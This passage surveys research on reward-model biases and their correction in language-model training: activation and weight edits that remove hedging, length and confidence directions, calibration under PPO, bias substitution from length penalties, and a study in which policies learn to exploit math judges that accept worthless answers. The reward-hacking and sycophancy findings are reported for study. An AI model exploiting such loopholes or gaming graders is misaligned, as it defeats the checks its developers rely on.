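Retraining changes many weights at once. Fein and colleagues instead made a small edit just before the reward model computes its score. Write h for the reward model's activations at the last token. To find a direction for hedging, they collected h for hedged answers and for the same answers without the hedge. The direction, or probe, is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

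p = (average h with the hedge − average h without it) / length of this difference

They then subtracted the part of each new h that lies along p:

edited h = h − α (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1, nothing along p remains. To remove several directions, they first made them perpendicular to one another and then subtracted each.

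Most reward models compute the score as r = w · h + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b a constant. For these models, the edit has a simple effect:

edited score = r − α (p · h)(w · p)

If p · h is 3 for a hedged answer and 1 for a direct one, and w · p is −0.5, this direction lowers the hedged answer's score by one point relative to the direct answer's. Setting α to 0.5 halves that difference, and setting it to 1 removes it. At 1.5 the edit overcorrects, and the direction instead raises the hedged answer's relative score by half a point.

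The formula also guarantees that a full-strength edit succeeds on the examples used to build the probe, because it makes the average scores of the hedged and direct answers in that set exactly equal, whatever the reason for the original difference. The informative results come from new questions, which Fein and colleagues kept separate.

On new questions, the edit almost eliminated the loss of accuracy from hedging. It also made the preference for direct answers depend more on whether the model had identified the correct answer. Before the edit, the Skywork model built on Llama penalised hedged correct answers on MMLU almost equally often whether or not it had identified the answer. After the edit, it preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time when it had identified the answer and 33.7% when it had not. The activations already contained information about the model's own reliability, but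 the penalty for hedging had outweighed it.

Some edits went too far. Before editing, the smallest Skywork model scored a wrong MMLU answer higher with a hedge than without one only 2.9% of the time. After editing, it did so 82.9% of the time, which is the right preference when the answer is wrong. But the edited model ranked a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one 78.2% of the time on MMLU and only 46.8% on PlausibleQA, so a direction that works for one set of questions can be less useful for another.

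### Confidence ratings and edit strength

Fein and colleagues also built probes for the endings "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" and "confidence: high" and removed all three directions. The next table shows how strongly the confidence level each reward model preferred correlates with whether it had answered correctly (higher is better).

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
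|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork, smallest | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork, built on Llama | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, making it the best calibrated of the five. It cut the correlation by more than half for the two models built on Llama, which had started with the highest values. Fein and colleagues suggest that in well-calibrated models the confidence directions also contain information about correctness, so full removal discards some of it. A half-strength edit helped the AllenAI model and left the Llama-based Skywork model roughly unchanged.

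These results make the choice of α part of the method, because the direction alone doesn't determine the right strength. A team that tries three strengths and reports the best one will overstate the benefit, so it should choose α on one set of questions and measure the result on another.

### The cost in accuracy and the best-of-N test

On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction lowered the average accuracy of the five reward models from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing several directions together gave the same average. Removing the confidence directions changed the accuracy of each of the four newer models by at most 0.6 points. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss stayed below 5 points, and it clearly did. This limit is generous, since about 5 points separate the five best models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

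The margins can change far more than the accuracy, as an earlier example showed. Removing the hedging direction from another Skywork model shrank the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.22 points to 5.23, although the accuracy of all three Skywork models stayed within 0.6 points of the original. A developer who used the edited model for policy training would probably have to rescale its scores.

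Removing the length direction cut the DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose mathematics solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its accuracy on concise ones, which confirms that the higher figure came from the solutions' length. The AllenAI model had penalised verbosity, and the same edit raised its accuracy on the verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% while barely changing its accuracy on the concise ones.

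For the AllenAI model, however, the edit also raised the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.369 to 0.441. Removing a penalty for verbosity can have this effect because the penalty lowers the correlation. Whether the edited model is less biased about length therefore depends on the test.

Fein and colleagues also tested the length edit in best-of-N sampling, which is closer to how developers use reward models. They used 64 responses to each of the 512 prompts described earlier, which come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. They built a new length probe from the longest and shortest responses to 293 other prompts. The edit reduced the average magnitude of the correlation between length and score within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. After an adjustment for length, the judge preferred the edited model's selections to the original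 model's for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, the AllenAI model, it preferred the edited model's selections 46.2% of the time.

On grade-school mathematics, where the answers can be checked, the edit raised the average accuracy of the selected solutions from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four reward models changed by 0.2 points or less. Their scores already hardly varied with length among solutions to the same question, so the edit had little to correct.

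Fein and colleagues compared their edit with an earlier correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how score depends on length across all prompts and subtracts that estimate from the score. On the AlpacaEval responses, Huang's correction cut the average magnitude of the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average magnitude was 0.116, slightly higher than with no correction. A developer who checked only the pooled figure would have concluded that the length bias was gone.

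### Other ways to edit a reward model

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit the weights w instead of the activations:

edited w = w − λ [(w · C) / (C · C)] C

C is a direction associated with an attribute such as length or confidence, and λ is the strength of the edit. If C points the same way as Fein and colleagues' p, and λ equals α, the two edits give identical scores. The methods differ in how they find the direction and decide when to use it. BiasReducer first trains a small network to represent each attribute as a single number, using both natural differences between responses and deliberate rewrites. C is the covariance between this number and the activations over ordinary responses. For a new dataset, BiasReducer selects the attributes that seem to affect the scores most, without preference labels.

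Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, 18.0 points on a set of Arena comparisons where style conflicts with the human choice, and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias. As with the earlier debiasing methods, the first two gains could come from a general penalty on elaborate responses, so the edited models also need to be tested on pairs where the better response is the more elaborate one.

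Liu and colleagues also tried the direction that their network uses to reconstruct each attribute. Single edits along it gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 points using the covariance, so a direction that represents an attribute well may be a poor one to remove. However, the covariance also includes whatever else varies with the attribute in ordinary responses. If longer responses are also more complete, an edit for length may remove some of the reward for completeness. The hedging probe avoids most of this problem by comparing versions of the same answer.

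Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, edits individual neurons throughout the network. They first find neurons whose activations correlate with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. When the reward model scores a response, they replace these neurons' activations with their median values. The edit affects 1.7% of the neurons in the small GRM model and 0.085% in FsfairX.

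The edit had mixed results. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. When the two reward models chose between responses for a new preference dataset, the share of pairs in which GRM preferred the longer response fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. FsfairX's length bias did not fall (its share stayed at about 63%), possibly because the edit changed so few neurons.

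Most of the neurons that correlated with these features were in the early layers, which suggests that the network represents surface features early. But a neuron that correlates with length may not influence the score, and it may be tracking something else that varies with length.

### Why a successful edit does not reveal the origin

Editing activations is an intervention, so it can show cause and effect inside the reward model. If removing the hedging direction raises the scores of hedged answers to new questions, the scores depended on something along that direction. That something may not be hedging alone, because the probe's direction also includes any effect of the hedge's extra length and first-person wording on the activations.

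The edit does not show how the dependence arose. Suppose two reward models have the same w and the same hedging direction, but one learned to penalise hedges from preference pairs and the other acquired the association in pretraining. The same edit changes their scores in the same way, because the formula contains only w, h and p. Fein and colleagues built their probes from questions and answers they chose themselves, not from the reward models' training data, and they did not examine how much of each bias the base model had already learned.

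Combining the two kinds of experiment would help identify what causes the penalty. A team could train reward models from the same base model, some on pairs with a suspected pattern and others on pairs without it, and save copies during training. They could then measure (p · h)(w · p) for hedged and direct answers in each copy. If the penalty grew only in the models trained on pairs with the pattern, those pairs would be a cause of it.

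### Why user agreement resisted removal

Fein and colleagues tried the same method on agreement with a user's suggested answer. They built the probe from responses that agreed with the suggestion and responses that gave a different answer. For the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, removing the direction lowered agreement with wrong suggestions on BigBench from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the reward model had got wrong by itself, agreement with a correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its agreement with helpful ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

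The probe measures agreement with the user, so subtracting p · h penalizes agreement even when the user is right. Penalizing only harmful agreement would require a direction that separates agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find such a direction and measured them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. The AUCs ranged from 0.491 to 0.771 across the five reward models, where 0.5 is chance.

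The same kind of classifier scored 0.812 to 1.000 when separating hedged answers from direct ones, and removing one direction lowered this to between 0.516 and 0.561. That direction therefore held nearly all the linear information about hedging. These figures are not directly comparable with those for agreement, which come from separating two kinds of agreement. Agreement itself may be just as easy to detect as hedging.

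Retraining could suit this bias better, since it can teach a reward model to respond to the same cue differently in different cases, as Leng and colleagues' loss does with confidence numbers. The training data would pair each question with both right and wrong suggestions and always label the correct answer as chosen, so that the suggestion carries no information about which response is better. A reward model trained this way might also stop using correct suggestions on questions it can't answer, so after retraining, a test would have to measure agreement with both correct and wrong suggestions again.

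## Training a language model against the reward

The tests described so far score existing text, but developers mostly want to know how a language model will write after training on the scores. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model may favour three spaces between words, but a language model trained against it may never learn to write that way.

How far a cue spreads depends on both the reward model and the starting policy. As the derivation of DPO showed, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref times e^(r/β). If a cue adds m points to every response that contains it and is independent of the rest of the score, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the cue by e^(m/β). With m = 1 and β = 1, a policy that started with the cue in half of its responses would end up using it in 73% of them. A policy that started with the cue in one of every 10,000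 responses would still use it in fewer than three. A smaller β allows a much larger increase in theory, but the policy can learn from a bonus only after writing a response that earns it.

In real text, cues do have connections with the rest of the score. When β is large, so that training moves the policy only slightly, the share of responses with the cue changes by roughly

(1/β) × p(1 − p) × (mean score with the cue − mean score without it)

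where p is the starting share and both means cover the policy's own responses to the prompt. The last factor is the naive estimate, confounds included. If a policy's confident answers are more often correct, training will make it more confident even under a reward model that scores only correctness. A randomised test is the right way to decide whether a reward model is biased, but predicting a policy's behaviour also requires the correlations in that policy's own text. In Hahm and colleagues' keyword experiment, the two quantities differed by a factor of 14.

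### Calibration error

Leng and colleagues measure overconfidence with expected calibration error, which compares stated confidence with accuracy. An experimenter sorts a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

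Suppose a model gives 80 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60 right, then gives 20 answers with a confidence of 0.5 and gets 12 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, so the error is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14.

The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and it also depends on accuracy. A model whose confidence is always 100% has an error of 1 − accuracy, so its error falls if it gets more answers right, even though its confidence hasn't changed. Adding accuracy and error gives a useful check, because average confidence can't exceed the sum and equals it if every group is overconfident.

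### Stated confidence after PPO

Leng and colleagues started from a Llama3-8B model that had been fine-tuned on example answers but had not gone through RLHF. They trained it with PPO on 20,480 prompts in four ways. Ordinary PPO used unmodified prompts and Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture, the reward model with the strong preference for high confidence numbers. The second version used the same reward model but added the confidence-query prompt to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. PPO-M used the same modified prompts with the reward model retrained on random confidence numbers. PPO-C also used modified prompts, but with the original reward model and a different reward calculation.

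The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The models had to answer with only a letter and a confidence number.

| Training | CommonsenseQA error | CommonsenseQA accuracy | TruthfulQA error | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.208 | 71.8% | 0.461 | 41.1% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.425 | 46.5% |
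| Confidence prompt, old reward model | 0.222 | 77.5% | 0.548 | 44.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 77.1% | 0.399 | 47.0% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 77.0% | 0.349 | 44.6% |

Ordinary PPO improved calibration on these two datasets, although Leng and colleagues write in their summary that it makes calibration worse. Across all six datasets with direct answers, the calibration error of Llama3-8B fell on four and rose on two, grade-school mathematics and object counting. The error of their other model, Mistral-7B, rose on five of the six, but by less than 0.02 each time.

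Stated confidence may still have risen. On CommonsenseQA, the sum of accuracy and calibration error rose from 0.926 to 0.937, which suggests that confidence rose slightly and accuracy rose more. The pattern is clearer when Llama3-8B reasons step by step on grade-school mathematics. Ordinary PPO raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and cut its calibration error from 0.437 to 0.257, while the sum rose from 0.985 to 0.996. The model was already close to full confidence, and its calibration improved because it got more answers right.

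The confidence prompt changed the outcome. With the old reward model, accuracy plus calibration error on CommonsenseQA reached 0.997, so the policy probably stated the maximum confidence almost every time. On grade-school mathematics, the sum was exactly 1 and the AUC was exactly 0.5, so confidence did not separate correct answers from wrong ones. A policy that states a confidence of 10 for every answer would produce both figures.

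PPO-M used the same starting model and prompts and differed only in its reward model. Its error was lower by 0.10 on CommonsenseQA (1,221 questions) and by 0.15 on TruthfulQA (817 questions). Differences this large on this many questions are unlikely to come from the choice of questions, but a single figure per method doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. This comparison is the best evidence that the preference Leng and colleagues found on fixed text also affects a policy trained on the scores.

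A policy can reach a lower error without getting better at recognising its own mistakes. On CommonsenseQA, the AUC was 0.589 before RLHF, 0.557 with PPO-M and 0.584 with PPO-C. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C had the lowest error but an AUC of 0.486, slightly worse than chance. Much of the improvement in error therefore came from stating lower confidence in general. On TruthfulQA, for example, the confidence score given most often was 10 with ordinary PPO and 9 with PPO-M.

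PPO-C removes the confidence number before the reward model scores the answer, then puts confidence back into the reward with a formula:

reward = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5) = a + 2s(r − a)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, r is the score of the answer without that number, and a is a running average of recent scores. Stated confidence works like the stake in a bet that the answer is better than average. If an answer scores 2 points above average, its reward is 3.6 points above average with s = 0.9 and 0.8 points above with s = 0.2. If it scores 2 points below average, its reward is below average by the same amounts.

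Because the reward is linear in the confidence s, the policy's best choice is always 10 if it expects to beat the average and 0 if it doesn't. The formula also compares scores from different prompts, even though those scores have no common zero.

One variant of PPO-C shows that overconfidence can arise without a biased reward model. When Leng and colleagues kept the threshold *a* fixed at its initial value, the CommonsenseQA error rose to 0.225, and accuracy plus error was again 0.997. The reward model never received the confidence number in this run, so a preference for high numbers can't be the cause. This likely happened because the policy's scores soon rose above the threshold, which made a high stake profitable for nearly every answer.

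### How a correction can pass its own test

Corrections for reward bias usually target a single feature, most often length. Lamparth and colleagues ask what happens to the other features when a policy trains on the corrected reward. They start from a measure called linear reliance, the set of weights that best predicts the score from the features across the audit distribution:

score = g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … + remainder

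The remainder is uncorrelated with every feature. A simple correction for length subtracts g₁ × length from every score. Refitting the weights on the same texts then gives exactly zero for length and leaves the other weights unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so the correction will always pass a test of length reliance on those texts.

The weights can be very different on other texts. In a simulation with a curved reward, Lamparth and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed only the targeted feature's average in the audit texts. The feature's weight went from 1.0 to −1.4. Subtracting the weight of 1.0 lowered the true quality of the trained policy's responses, and subtracting the weight of −1.4 raised it.

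The effect of the length correction by Huang and colleagues also depends on the texts. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the AlpacaEval responses, the within-prompt correlation between length and score was negative after the correction for all four newer reward models. On grade-school mathematics, the correlation was positive after the correction for all five reward models, and best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

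Outcomes are classified by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward, according to whether true quality changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-operation | Neutral bias substitution |
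| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Another category, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers corrections whose outcome depends on the texts used to estimate them, as in the simulation. The classification uses averages, so it misses some changes. For example, if half of the responses become more confident and the other half less so, the average may not change.

### Why audit scores cannot settle the outcome

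Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably separate successful mitigation from contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audited response.

An audit score depends on the audit texts and the rewards but not on the starting policy. The proof therefore holds the texts and rewards fixed and constructs four starting policies that lead to the four outcomes. Every audit score is the same in all four cases, so none can be used to distinguish the outcomes.

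In a simple numerical example, each response is described by its length, stated confidence and correctness. Under the starting policy, these features follow a joint normal distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1, and confidence and correctness are uncorrelated throughout. The reward is the sum of all three features, while true quality is correctness alone. With β = 1, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward. Removing length from the reward therefore lowers each of the other two averages by that feature's correlation with length, or raises it if the correlation is negative.

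| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the harmful case, the starting policy's long answers tend to be both hesitant and correct. A reward for length had been lowering confidence and raising correctness, so removing it makes the policy's answers more confident and less correct.

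The theorem shows that audits can fail but doesn't show how often they do. It also assumes the same audit texts for every starting policy. In the example, a sample from each starting policy would reveal the correlations that decide the outcome. Benchmarks rarely use such samples, and a policy's outputs can move far from them during training.

A companion theorem states that an evaluator can identify the outcome by also examining text from policies trained on the original and corrected rewards. This nearly follows from the definitions, since the outcomes describe changes between those two policies. Identifying the outcome is difficult in practice because the evaluator needs a measure of true quality and a list of spurious features to track, and a feature missing from the list could change unnoticed.

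### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model and GRPO as the algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers subtracted a length penalty from the score:

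reward = score − λ × tokens / 100

There were four training runs for each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, a response that is 50 tokens shorter gains 4 points. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) to those with the largest penalty (λ = 8).

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
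| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions without answer options. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, did not change, so an evaluation with MMLU alone would not have shown the drop in accuracy. Since the runs differed only in the penalty and the random seed, the penalty probably caused both the higher confidence and the lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution.

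They describe the cause as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, but the experiment doesn't establish this. A policy under pressure to be brief may drop hedges and reasoning because they take up space. In the worked example, too, confidence rises only because of its correlation with length, and would rise just as much if the reward gave it no weight. Repeating the runs with the confidence and hedging directions removed from the reward model's activations could test whether the model's preference for confidence contributes.

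Correlations in existing text don't always predict such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the prompt and the model. This suggests that a length penalty might increase sycophancy, but in the GRPO runs the policy did not change its answer under pressure from the user significantly more or less often. The two tests measure different kinds of agreement, and the policy may not have resembled the eight models.

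They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to certify that its correction succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these, including the activation edit by Fein and colleagues, the evidence comes from the new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Another twelve found better quality in a policy's responses but did not report changes across a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in quality at the policy level. This is a demanding standard, and many of the corrections may well have succeeded without meeting it.

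Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, using at least two starting policies from different model families. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

### Does reward bias explain overconfidence?

After 600 steps of GRPO without a length penalty, the policy's stated confidence was still at the level of the starting model. The Skywork reward model used for training strongly favored unhedged answers in tests by Fein and colleagues, so this result is surprising if biased reward models explain why RLHF produces overconfident language models, as Leng and colleagues propose. The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for this.

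| | PPO experiment | GRPO experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama3-8B, before RLHF | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a finished assistant |
| Reward model | Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
| Evidence of bias | Favours high numbers on rejected responses | Penalises hedges, even on correct answers |
| Training prompts | Mixed collection, with or without the confidence prompt | UltraFeedback |
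| Stated confidence | Near the maximum with the confidence prompt, little change without it | No change without a length penalty |

Meta had already trained the starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on human preferences, so any increase in confidence from that kind of training may have happened earlier. The reward models may also differ in how they treat numbers. A model that penalizes "I'm not entirely sure" does not necessarily reward "Confidence: 9". The Skywork model had the best calibration of the five that Fein and colleagues tested with confidence words.

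The most important difference is probably the prompts. UltraFeedback consists mainly of ordinary requests, which rarely call for a confidence number, so the closest counterpart in the other experiment is ordinary PPO, where confidence also changed little. In that experiment, confidence approached the maximum only when some training prompts included a request for a confidence number, which gave the policy many chances to earn the bonus.

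The results therefore support a narrower claim than Leng and colleagues make. A biased reward model can make a policy overconfident if the policy states its confidence during training. This effect does not explain most of the overconfidence in their Llama3-8B models, because the version without RLHF already had an error of 0.208 on CommonsenseQA. A more direct test would train the same starting model with each reward model, with and without the confidence prompt.

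### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

If a policy can learn only from responses it actually writes, an audit should measure how often the starting policy produces a flaw as well as how the scorer treats it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea with language models that judge whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, for example a bare claim that the answer is right. For each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, the researchers calculated

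exposure = share of the policy's responses with the flaw × share of such responses the judge accepts

The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these answers by itself in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore mixed each kind into the policy's fine-tuning data at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, and rotated the rates between runs. The rates were unrelated to how easily a judge accepted each flaw, so the experiment could separate the two factors.

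They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven different judges, and in 12 of those runs the policy learned to exploit a flaw. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training, was highest for the flaw that the policy exploited first. The last column shows how well the measure separates exploited flaws from unexploited ones, based on the 24 runs with the four main judges.

| Measure before training | First exploited flaw ranked top | AUC |
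|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of production alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall inaccuracy | Cannot rank flaws | 0.379 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the more accurate judges tended to be the ones the policy exploited. In one comparison on difficult problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The acceptance rate predicted fairly well which flaws the policy might exploit, but it identified the one the policy exploited first only half the time.

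Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In four of these, they blocked one flaw with a fixed rule, and exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first in three of the four. In the other six, they seeded only two flaws, in a combined 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose the pairs so that exposure and one of its two factors alone gave different predictions. The predictions from exposure were correct in all six runs, and the exploitation also began within the predicted range of training steps.

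The difficulty of the problems mattered as well. The policy exploited flaws only on difficult problems, even though some flaws had high exposure on easy ones. GRPO divides each response's advantage over its group's average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a fraction q of the responses, an accepted response receives an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

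This is 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of the responses and 0.7 if it accepts 64%. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore influences training much more when the judge accepts few honest answers.

These results come from one small policy, 300 steps of training and flaws that the researchers planted. The scorers also gave yes-or-no verdicts, while a reward model gives a graded score. For a reward model, the closest equivalent to exposure is the formula at the start of this section, which multiplies p(1 − p) by the score difference in the policy's own responses. Lyu and colleagues did not test this formula, but the same reasoning fits the PPO results. A policy that almost never states a confidence number gains little from a reward model's preference for high ones, and the confidence-query prompt gets the policy to state a number.

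An audit of the starting policy also becomes outdated as training proceeds. In several runs, a second flaw replaced the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once most responses in a group contain the same accepted flaw, responses with that flaw no longer score much above the group's average, so a rarer flaw with a higher acceptance rate can take over. To catch such changes, a team has to repeat the audit on text that the policy writes during training.
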